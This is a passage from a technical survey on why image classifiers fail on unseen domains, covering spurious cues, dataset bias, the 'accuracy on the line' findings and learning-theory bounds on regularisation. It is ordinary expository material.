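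Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They blurred away fine texture, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
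| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. But by their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the test may understate how much the networks depend on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), which uses clearer test images, still finds that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise texture more often than shape (63% against 46%).

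The improvement between the two versions of ResNet-50 is more reliable evidence, because they differ only in training. The cues a network relies on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended heavily on texture, and that most of those trained on medical images depended on colour. Colour is useful for diagnosis in tissue slides, but it also varies with each hospital's stains.

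### Traces of where an image came from

A network can learn a domain-specific cue only if images from different domains differ in ways it can detect. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this by training a simple classifier to identify which of 12 popular datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On images from five datasets, cropped to show only a car, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One of these datasets favoured side views and another had many racing cars.

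They also trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Average precision was 53.4% on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the others. Each dataset served equally often as source and as target, so differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out in the averages.

Larger and more varied datasets have not removed these differences. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three huge collections of web images. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

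The network did more than memorise its training images. When Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection, a network could memorise small training sets but classified new images no better than chance. When the sets came from different collections, the network still scored 68.4% after they shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels, so it did not depend only on invisible traces of image processing.

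With 10,000 training images per dataset, regularising with data augmentation raised the network's accuracy at identifying an image's source dataset from 43.2% to 72.4%. Augmentation made memorising harder, and the network became better at detecting patterns specific to each dataset. Restricting the network's size, another form of regularisation, did not stop it from learning these patterns either. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% when trained on a million images per dataset.

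However, these networks were trained to find differences between datasets. Training a network to recognise objects encourages it to use such differences only if they correlate with the labels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, whose traces people can barely see, and varied how often images were saved with their class's setting. As the link between setting and class grew stronger, ResNet-50 became more accurate on test images with the same link and less accurate on the original test images.

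The loss was noticeable only when the link was strong. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), the natural association between class and compression in ImageNet is 0.047, so compression alone probably does little harm there. Associations with camera settings can be much stronger. In a large set of web images, Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.255 between the topic of a picture and a combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Networks trained on a subset with a stronger association were more easily misled by the type of camera and recognised the content of images less well.

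More general models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on cases where a familiar association is misleading. Even the best models often relied on the association. Further training on synthetic examples helped with associations absent from those examples but lowered the models' overall performance.

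## Is overfitting to source domains the main cause of the failure?

Classifiers can learn cues that hold only in their source domains, but these cues may not cause most of the accuracy lost on new domains. A classifier might also do badly on a new domain because it is not very good at the task in general, because its last layer combines good features badly, or because the source images don't contain enough information to determine how to classify the target images.

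### Accuracy on the line

Researchers who compare many models seldom find classifiers that gain accuracy on their source domains by learning cues that reduce their accuracy on the target. Some classifiers should do this if overfitting to the sources is the main cause of the failure. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by closely following the original procedures. Classifiers were less accurate on the new test sets, but those that did better on the old ones also did better on the new ones. Taori and colleagues (2020) reported the same trend.

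Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked whether the trend holds for other shifts and kinds of model. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and compared each one's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted one. They rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models then fell close to a straight line. An R² of 1 in the table would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

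| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | a rebuilt test set, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | new cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 |

Changing the amount of regularisation, the size of the model or the length of training mostly moved models along the line relating accuracy on the old distribution to accuracy on the new one. On this evidence, regularisation helps on a new distribution only if it also helps on the old one. In iWildCam, however, the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning seemed to change the relation between the two accuracies.

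Miller and colleagues also describe a simple mathematical model in which classifiers lose accuracy without having learned any domain-specific cue. Two classes of points lie around the centres μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ in every direction. In the new domain, the centres are α times as far apart, the noise is γ times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. If the points have many coordinates, any linear classifier trained on the source approximately satisfies

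Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the source is about 87.5% accurate on the target, and one that is 90% accurate on the source is about 81.5% accurate. Both do worse on the target because it is noisier, but the better classifier is still more accurate. The formula works because a random direction is almost unrelated to the features the classifier uses. It can fail when the shift affects exactly those features, for example when a cue reverses.

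However, comparing models can't reveal a weakness they all share. If every network learned the same domain-specific cues to a similar degree, the whole line would be lower but the models would still lie on it. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, which could classify CIFAR-10 images without further training because CIFAR-10's classes are a subset of ImageNet's. These networks had no opportunity to fit the peculiarities of the original CIFAR-10, and they lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the usual trend would predict, but they still lost some. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from fitting the source distribution, and part from harder images. These rebuilt test sets are a much milder shift than a new hospital or a new drawing style, so the proportions could differ for those larger shifts.

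### Where the trend breaks

Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue slides from five hospitals, doesn't follow the trend. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy at the new hospital, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the training images. In nearly all of the networks, longer training raised accuracy at the source hospitals slightly and lowered it at the new one.

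The source accuracies covered only a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that encouraged each to rely on different features. Across these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell, as expected from overfitting to source domains. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Earlier comparisons also pooled many different networks, which could easily have hidden the pattern.

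They found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, not all of them image datasets. One of the four is Waterbirds, whose training set shows most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Classifiers on Waterbirds are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is their accuracy on the combination of bird and background they handle worst. Worst-group accuracy tended to fall as accuracy on the familiar mixture of backgrounds rose.

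*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides broader but less direct evidence. It tests ten ways of predicting target accuracy without target labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. One method ranks models by how often they agree with one another on target images, and it tends to work where accuracy on the line holds. The correlation between this ranking and the models' ranking by actual target accuracy was 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.909 on PACS, but 0.422 on TerraIncognita and −0.637 on Camelyon17.

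Models with higher source accuracy can also do better on a target domain overall but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images each one classified correctly. They then searched for sets of target images on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models they had not used in the search.

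In TerraIncognita, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.89 over all pictures from the target camera but −0.77 over a chosen set of 1,000. The chosen pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training pictures, with bobcats centred and in daylight. The table shows the largest sets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Target | Target images | Largest set with a negative trend | Share |
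|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita, one camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Random sets of images kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend. The search therefore found more than difficult images, although a search for negative trends is bound to find some. Misleading cues could explain the negative trends, but so could labelling errors, because a better classifier is more likely to give a mislabelled image its true class, which then counts as an error. Differences in the rules hospitals use to label X-rays can also produce a negative trend.

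### Do the benchmarks test for misleading cues?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), questions what the trend means. It derives conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a classifier relies on a misleading cue, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a simple version of such a condition: the cue's correlation with the label must reverse or become much weaker in the target domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues still found the trend in most of the leading datasets they audited, and concluded that these datasets are poor tests of reliance on misleading cues.

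A benchmark can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a misleading cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that learned to detect the chest tube doctors insert to treat the condition. It could miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. Yet it may still score well at a second hospital if doctors there also insert tubes.

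This argument supports the general worry about misleading cues but weakens the case that these cues explain the accuracy losses on these benchmarks. If a cue works as well in the target domain as in the source domains, relying on it can't be why accuracy fell.

Other work also separates the two problems. According to *Spawrious* (2023), Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite that was designed to link a cue to the label. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) argues that in domain generalization, domain-specific features such as drawing style don't correlate with the classes at all. That seems too strong for TerraIncognita, where some species are much more common at some cameras than at others, so the background helps predict the species.

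A cue can also cause errors without reversing, for example when the fallen log is missing at a new camera. This is a milder kind of overfitting to source domains, and it may not show up in a trend across models if they all rely on such cues to a similar degree.

### Good features and a bad last layer

Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which weighs these numbers to choose a class. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022) and Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) proposed that ordinary training already produces good enough features and that the last layer is the main problem.

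Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues each trained a network in the ordinary way, then froze the feature extractor and retrained only the last layer on different data. Rosenfeld and colleagues used images from the target domain. Kirichenko and colleagues used data in which a cue such as the background no longer predicted the label, for example bird pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. In both cases, the network then did well under the shift. Suppose one feature responds to a duck's bill and another to water. Ordinary training gives weight to both, and retraining the last layer on balanced pictures reduces the weight on water without the network having to relearn how to detect a bill.

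These experiments show that the features contain the necessary information, but not that a developer could have found the right weights from the source images. A developer facing an unseen domain has no target images and may not know which cue to balance. Retraining on ordinary source images would give weight to the water again.

Even suitable data may not be enough if the sample is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several corrections on datasets that mostly had only two validation images for each rare combination of class and cue. Last-layer retraining performed poorly under these conditions. Trying many settings could also produce a model that classified both images correctly by chance and so looked better than it was.

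Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, question whether the last layer's usual input features are the best ones to use. They froze trained networks and fitted new linear classifiers to the outputs of earlier layers. With many labelled images from the shifted distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the usual features by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.3 points on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Vision transformers gained at most 1.3 points.

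Earlier layers also helped when the new classifier learned only from source images. The gain was about 20 points on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. But Uselis and Oh still used labelled images from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, so a developer without such images might not get this gain.

If earlier layers retain information that later ones lose, the last layer is not the only cause of the failure. A last layer that gives too much weight to water has itself overfitted to the source domains. Last-layer retraining is therefore better evidence of where in the network overfitting occurs than of whether it occurs.

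### Splitting the target error into four parts

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to measure how much each part of the network contributes. They calculate four error rates for a trained network:

- E₀ is its error on the source domains.
- E₁ is the lowest target error that any last layer could achieve with the network's features.
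- E₂ is the target error of a last layer fitted to source and target images together.
- E₃ is the network's actual target error.

The differences between these rates divide the target error into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Size | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | E₀ | The network has not learned the source task, for example because a penalty was too strong. |
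| Test set inseparability | E₁ − E₀ | The features don't separate the classes in the target. |
| Training-test misalignment | E₂ − E₁ | The features separate the target classes, but no single last layer works well for both sources and target. |
| Classifier non-invariance | E₃ − E₂ | A last layer that works for both exists, but training found a different one. |

Suppose the four error rates are 5%, 12%, 15% and 29%. Underfitting then accounts for 5 points of the 29% target error, inseparability for 7, misalignment for 3 and the choice of last layer for 14. Galstyan and colleagues estimate E₁ and E₂ by fitting a logistic regression to the features, which requires labelled images from the new domain.

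They applied this to a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour within a domain, and the colours change randomly between domains. For nearly all training methods they tried, underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, but the error on new domains was usually above 80%. Misalignment and the choice of last layer accounted for almost all of this error. The networks had kept enough information about shape to recognise the digits but classified them by colour.

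On Camelyon17, for the networks that did well, inseparability accounted for the largest part of the error at the fourth hospital. At the fifth, the choice of last layer mattered most early in training. Later, the features often became worse at separating tumour from normal tissue there, by an amount that varied greatly between random seeds. The main cause of failure can therefore change during a single training run.

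High inseparability could also mean that the target images are hard to classify. To see whether fixed features would do better, Galstyan and colleagues froze the features of a network trained on ImageNet images without labels, then trained only a last layer on images from the source hospitals.

| Network, with plain training on the source hospitals | Error at fourth hospital | Error at fifth hospital |
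|---|---|---|
| All layers trained from a random start | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Pretrained features frozen, last layer trained | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The images from the fifth hospital can't be very hard, since the second network misclassified only 7.0% of them without having been trained on any images from that hospital. Most of the first network's 28.7% error rate must come from what it learned or failed to learn. But the second network also had a different design and had been trained on over a million other pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from freezing the features.

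### When the source images don't determine the answer

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes a problem that can look like overfitting. A training task is underspecified if it allows many models that do equally well on held-out source images but behave differently elsewhere. On Camelyon17, for example, models with similar source accuracy vary widely in accuracy outside the source domains. Some of these models may rely on domain-specific cues, but source accuracy gives no reason to choose them over the ones that don't.

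Teney and colleagues distinguish underspecification from misspecification, in which the models with the highest source accuracy are not the ones with the highest target accuracy. The original Colored MNIST is misspecified because colour predicts the source labels better than shape does. If a classifier can recognise bobcats equally well by their ears or by the log in the image, the task is only underspecified.

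A well-chosen regulariser can favour the ears without lowering source accuracy when the task is underspecified. If the task is misspecified, the regulariser has to lower source accuracy to raise target accuracy, as the penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues did on Colored MNIST.

A target domain may also have different labels for the same images. Suppose two hospitals disagree about 10% of X-rays, all showing borderline hearts that the first hospital calls enlarged and the second calls normal. A classifier that reproduces the first hospital's labels perfectly will be wrong on 10% of the images at the second. The first hospital's data contain no information about the second hospital's rule, so no regulariser can be relied on to recover it. Calling this overfitting would be misleading, because even a perfect classifier for the source domain would fail in the same way.

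### Telling the explanations apart

Plotting source accuracy against target accuracy gives a first indication of whether overfitting to source domains is the main cause. The table adapts a scheme from Teney and colleagues, who took most of the examples from experiments by Wenzel and colleagues (2022).

| Pattern across models or during training | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | general weakness | DomainNet, from clipart to sketches |
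| Similar source accuracy, very different target accuracy | underspecification | PACS, from sketches to photos |
| Target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises | overfitting to source domains | Camelyon17, within one training run |
| Target accuracy is low for every model | a shift too severe for anything to carry over, or changed labels | DomainNet, from infographics to quick drawings |

Further tests can separate explanations that produce the same pattern. If a model trained on labelled target images also does badly, the target is hard. If separate models do well on the source and on the target but no single model does well on both, similar images are probably labelled differently in the two domains. If a single model trained on a mixture of source and target images does well on both, a suitable classifier exists and training on the sources alone failed to find it. Removing or swapping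 a suspected cue then shows whether the source-trained model relied on it.

Adding source images is another way to test whether overfitting is the main cause. On a version of Colored MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares plain training with training on grey digits, which have no colour cue. Plain training was 13 points less accurate on the shifted test set with 500 training images, but only 3 points less accurate with 2,000. Most of the initial gap was therefore due to a shortage of images, although the colour cue was present at both sizes. On the original Colored MNIST, however, more images would not help.

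Comparing a pretrained model's target accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the sources also shows whether the fine-tuning did harm or merely failed to help. For example, fine-tuning CLIP on African pictures lowered its accuracy on American animals.

By these tests, overfitting to source domains is clearly the right description when a cue predicts the labels well in the source domains but its correlation with them reverses in the target domain, as in Colored MNIST. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same with cues planted in clinical data. When the planted correlation was extreme, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it entirely and did worse than chance once it reversed.

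Overfitting also fits part of the accuracy loss on Camelyon17, because longer training can lower accuracy at the new hospital. But the large differences between seeds point to underspecification as well. For TerraIncognita and chest X-rays, the evidence is only suggestive, because many target images show a negative trend but nobody has shown that domain-specific cues cause most of it.

Overfitting to source domains explains the failure less well for the rebuilt ImageNet test set and for FMoW, where classifiers that do better on the source images reliably do better on the new ones too. In PACS, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that higher source accuracy went with lower accuracy on only about 6% of the sketches. A network that has seen only photographs, paintings and cartoons may fail on sketches mainly because it never learned to recognise an animal from a few lines, and removing domain-specific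 cues would not teach it to do so.

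## Why would regularisation help on an unseen domain?

Regularisation can only make some patterns in the source images harder to fit, since it adds no information to them. Learning theory gives a reason to expect that regularisation helps on new domains, and that new domains need more of it than new images from familiar domains do.

### Measuring how much a class of models can fit

The argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit pure chance. Take *N* training images and toss a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. Then search the class *F* for the model whose losses best follow the coins, with high losses on the heads and low losses on the tails. The complexity is this best model's score, averaged over all possible tosses:

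R(*N*) = E[ max over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) Σ σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

If the class contains only one model, the heads and tails cancel on average and the complexity is 0. At the other extreme, suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the class can produce every pattern of losses. The best model then has a loss of 1 on every head and 0 on every tail, so it scores ½ on average, the maximum.

For linear models with weights of length at most *B* and feature vectors of length at most *A*, R(*N*) is at most *AB*/√*N* for many common losses. A penalty on the size of the weights lowers *B*, which lowers this bound in proportion.

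### From new images to new domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, applied this measure to domain generalization. Suppose there are *n* source domains with *m* images each, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. They proved that, with confidence at least 1 − 2δ, every model in the class satisfies

new-domain loss ≤ source loss + 2R(*mn*) + 2R(*n*) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2*mn*)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

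The new-domain loss is the expected loss averaged over all domains that could occur, and the source loss is the average loss on the training images. The term 2R(*mn*) accounts for overfitting to individual images, and 2R(*n*), which uses only one image per domain, accounts for overfitting to the source domains. The last two terms allow for an unlucky draw of images and domains.

The coin tosses come from a step in the proof that pairs each source domain with one from an imagined second set of *n* domains, drawn from the same distribution. Both members of a pair were equally likely to end up in the training set, so a coin toss could have decided between them. A class of classifiers that can fit coin tosses can therefore do well on the source domains and badly on the domains paired with them.

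With three source domains and 1,000 images from each, the domain terms are much larger than the image terms. The table is for linear models with *AB* = 1 and δ = 0.05, so the bound holds with 90% confidence.

| Term | Over 3,000 images | Over 3 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.037 | 1.15 |
| Unlucky draw | 0.074 | 2.35 |

Each domain term is √1000, or about 32, times the matching image term. The loss can't exceed 1, but the term for an unlucky draw of domains is 2.35, so the bound guarantees nothing here. That term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains. With the 243 training cameras of iWildCam, it would be 0.26.

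The bound is more useful as a guide to how strongly to regularise. Suppose that halving the maximum length of the weights raises the source loss by 0.05. For new images from the same three domains, only the image complexity term matters, and it falls by just 0.018, so the bound rises. For new domains, the two complexity terms together fall by 0.60, so the bound falls. This compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, so it makes it plausible that stronger regularisation helps on new domains but doesn't prove it.

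The bound also assumes that the source and target domains are drawn independently from one distribution. This is reasonable for iWildCam, where Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, but less so for Camelyon17, where they chose the target hospital because its slides looked the most different. Li and colleagues allow domains to differ in their images, their labels or both, but the bound describes an average over domains, and rare kinds of domain have little effect on that average.

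A low-complexity classifier can also still rely on a simple domain-specific cue, such as colour in Colored MNIST. The bound doesn't rule out failure there, because the target domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed, is not a typical draw from the distribution that produced the source domains.

Another kind of theory uses the differences between domains directly. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) builds a penalty for linear models from the differences between two training environments. It defines a set of possible new environments, whose size depends on the strength of the penalty, and derives the worst loss a model can have in that set. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy on data like the training data. The protection doesn't extend to environments outside the set, and a new domain may be one of them.

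### Tests of the complexity argument

Li and colleagues tested their prediction with linear support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier with a single setting, *C*, that controls its complexity. They minimised *C* times the average loss plus the squared length of the weights, so a smaller *C* means stronger regularisation. They varied *C* from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰ on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita, SVIRO (whose domains are car models) and RotatedMNIST (whose domains are handwritten digits turned by different angles). The classifiers used raw pixels for RotatedMNIST and, for the other datasets, features from DINO, an image network pretrained without labels. These features stayed fixed, so they added nothing to the complexity of the class of classifiers.

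In one experiment, the classifiers were trained on all the domains and tested on held-out images from the same domains. In the other, one domain was left out of training and used for testing. The size of the training set was the same in both experiments, as was the size of the test set. Accuracy rose and then fell as *C* increased, and on all six datasets the best *C* was smaller for unseen domains than for domains used in training. The best *C* for the worst held-out domain was close to the best *C* for the average.

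This is good evidence for the prediction, because training a linear classifier has a single best solution and involves no early stopping or random starting weights. But Li and colleagues found the best *C* by looking at the test results, which a developer facing a new domain can't do. When they chose *C* from source data alone, validating on a left-out source domain usually led to stronger regularisation than validating on held-out images.

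Their evidence for neural networks is weaker. They trained small two-layer networks on fixed features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using plain training and seven other methods, with five random choices of settings each. They measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights and how far the first layer had moved from its starting values. Accuracy on new domains broadly followed this measure. Checkpoints saved every 300 steps from a single plain training run covered a similar range of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy spanning about 6 points on PACS.

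Li and colleagues concluded that the methods differ mainly in how strongly they limit complexity. The results are consistent with this, but longer training also changes which features a network uses, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of complexity.

### Can any method do much better than plain training?

The group later revised the paper as *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), where they compare plain training with the best that any method could achieve. They measure excess risk, which is the trained model's expected loss on new domains minus that of the best model in its class.

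Their first setting assumes covariate shift, so the correct label for an image never depends on its domain. The excess risk of plain training is then at most of the order of 1/√(*mn*) + 1/√*n*. They also prove that no training method can guarantee a better rate for all problems in this setting.

Suppose there are six possible domains, each consisting of copies of a single image, and that a coin toss decided each image's label. A classifier trained on three domains has seen at most three of the six images and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its expected error across all six domains is therefore at least 25%, even though a flexible model class contains a model that labels every image correctly. Collecting more images per domain doesn't help. The proof by Gouk and colleagues relies on domains of this kind, together with problems that have only one domain.

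Tumours look broadly similar from one hospital to the next, so hospitals are not like this. The theorem rules out a method that does much better on every conceivable problem, but a method could still do much better on the problems that occur in practice. The theorem also concerns rates, and the formulas of Gouk and colleagues leave roughly a factor of ten between the upper and lower limits. A method that halved the excess risk of plain training on every problem would not contradict them.

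The theorem also does not count against regularisation, because it compares methods that choose from the same class of models, while regularisation can change the class. Gouk and colleagues advise heavy regularisation when a developer knows only that the domains differ by covariate shift.

The revised paper also contains a version of the earlier bound that appears to be wrong. Its only allowance for an unlucky draw is 5√(ln(3/δ)/(2*mn*)), which shrinks with the total number of images and is 0.13 in the example with three domains. Suppose a class contains a single model, which is always right in half of all domains and always wrong in the other half, whose images are different. Both complexity terms are then 0. One time in eight, all three source domains come from the half where the model is right, so its source loss is 0 while its expected loss on a new domain is 0.5. The revised bound would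 put that expected loss at 0.13 or less with 95% confidence. The 2022 version avoids this error by allowing for an unlucky draw of domains. The comparison with plain training isn't affected, because it uses expected values.

Gouk and colleagues also studied two settings in which the domains have more in common. In one, the distance between any two domains is at most Δ, and a model's loss can't differ between two domains by more than the distance between them. The excess risk of plain training is then at most 2R(*mn*) + Δ, where the complexity R is averaged over possible training sets. If Δ is small, a few source domains are enough.

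In the other setting, the same images can occur in every domain, and each image is at most ρ times as likely in one domain as in another. A model's loss on a new domain is then at most ρ times its loss on a source domain. With ρ = 3, a model with 1% error on new images from a source domain has at most 3% error on a new domain. If strong regularisation raised the source error to 4%, this limit would rise to 12%.

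The best approach therefore depends on how the domains differ. If two cameras photograph the same kinds of scene in different proportions, fitting the source images well matters most. If one domain contains photographs and another contains sketches, ρ is infinite, so this guarantee no longer applies.

Choosing a model class that already ignores the differences between domains can help more than a general limit on complexity. Gouk and colleagues placed handwritten digits on a larger grid and treated each of the 1,369 possible positions as a domain. They compared a convolutional network that largely ignores position with a fully connected network, keeping the number of training images constant. When domains differed mainly in position, the convolutional network came close to its best performance with very few domains, while the fully connected network needed far more. When they also rotated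 the digits by an angle specific to each domain, the convolutional network needed more domains too, because its design does not ignore rotation.

### Doing well in every domain

An average over domains can hide complete failure in some of them. Dwork and colleagues therefore study a stricter goal, meeting a target error rate in nearly every new domain. In their example, one model has 30% error in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and 50% error in the rest. Plain training favours the second model because its average error is 25%, although with two classes it is no better than guessing in half of the domains.

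They analyse a method that instead minimises the error in the worst source domain. The number of domains it needs depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. A class of models shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some model's error is below the target by a margin in every domain of the first group and above the target in every domain of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

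If the dimension is *d* and some model meets the target in every domain with enough margin, then the share of new domains where the trained model misses the target is at most on the order of (*d* log² *n* + log(1/δ))/*n*. Doubling the number of source domains, *n*, roughly halves this bound, but lowers the 1/√*n* term for average loss by only about 30%. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, although for some families of domains they have to add a few extra domains.

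Regularisation may also help by lowering the dimension, since removing models from a class can't increase the number of domains it shatters and may reduce it. But the smaller class must still contain a model that works in every domain. A developer can't easily check whether the dimension has fallen, because it is generally hard to compute, or whether such a model remains, because the target domains are unseen.

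Two domains are close if any model that does well in one has a similar error in the other. If every domain is close to at least one of a few representatives, the dimension is no larger than the number of representatives. It is therefore at most 1 when all domains are close to each other. A regulariser that removes models whose errors vary between domains could move a family of domains towards this case.

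### Adding the geometry of the domains

Wang and colleagues object that bounds like Li and Gouk's treat domains as ordinary data points. A domain is a whole distribution of images, so two domains can be near each other or far apart. Wang and colleagues' own bound measures this distance by how far one distribution must be moved to match the other, after the network has turned the images into features.

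The bound's allowance for an unlucky draw of *n* source domains is proportional to √((*C* − 1) ln(2/δ)/(*Kn*)). *C* measures how much any one domain's features differ from the average over domains. It is 1 if features have the same distribution in every domain, and 3 for three equally common domains that share no features. *K* is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space, and is larger for a small sphere than for a large one. The allowance is therefore smaller for networks that give images from different domains similar features, which is what many penalties based on domain labels are meant to achieve.

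It still gives no practical guarantee for a few domains. With three source domains, *C* = 3, δ = 0.05 and the constant from their proof, *K* would have to be about 10 for this one term to fall below 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of curvature by forcing a network's features onto spheres of different sizes. On PACS, Office-Home and a set of digit images, smaller spheres usually narrowed the gap between target error and training error. The main exception was PACS with photographs as the target, where the gap was small for every size. A small sphere leaves less room to spread out the features, so it may act much like other limits on complexity.

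A smaller gap doesn't always mean higher target accuracy. A network that labels every image a dog has almost no gap if dogs are equally common in all domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports a milder version of this on most of the problems it examines, where methods designed for domain generalization had smaller gaps than plain training but lower target accuracy. It attributes this to the methods' penalties raising the source loss, which is the first term in the bound of Li and colleagues. It proposes reducing the penalty only in ways that don't raise the source loss.

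### When the best penalty is negative

Ridge regression, the simplest form of weight decay, allows exact answers instead of upper limits. It predicts a number from *p* features, using the weight vector *w* that minimises the average squared error on *N* examples plus λ‖*w*‖². A positive λ shrinks the weights towards zero, while a negative λ enlarges them.

With one feature of variance 1, no noise and a true weight of 1 in the source, ridge regression learns the weight 1/(1 + λ). The best penalty then depends on the true weight in the target:

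| True weight in the target | Best λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 |
| 2 | −½ |
| −1 | infinite, so that the model ignores the feature |

A positive penalty helps when the feature becomes less predictive in the target domain, as a domain-specific cue does, and hurts when the feature becomes more predictive. With several features, a single λ also shrinks the weights on the reliable ones.

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) worked out when the best ridge penalty is negative, for large numbers of features and examples. The best penalty can be negative even with fewer features than examples if the relation between features and outcome changes between source and target. Their example is a target in which every true weight is twice as large as in the source.

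If only the distribution of the features changes, the best penalty λ depends on how the signal is spread across them. When the true weights are random and favour no direction, the best λ is (*p*/*N*) divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. This formula doesn't depend on the target's features, so a developer could find the best penalty from source data alone. When the weights do favour some directions, the best penalty is still never negative if there are fewer features than examples.

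With more features than examples it can be negative. Suppose the training features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and write φ for *p*/*N*. The condition then amounts to

βᵀΣ₀β > *v* [‖β‖² + (φ/(φ − 1))³ *s*²]

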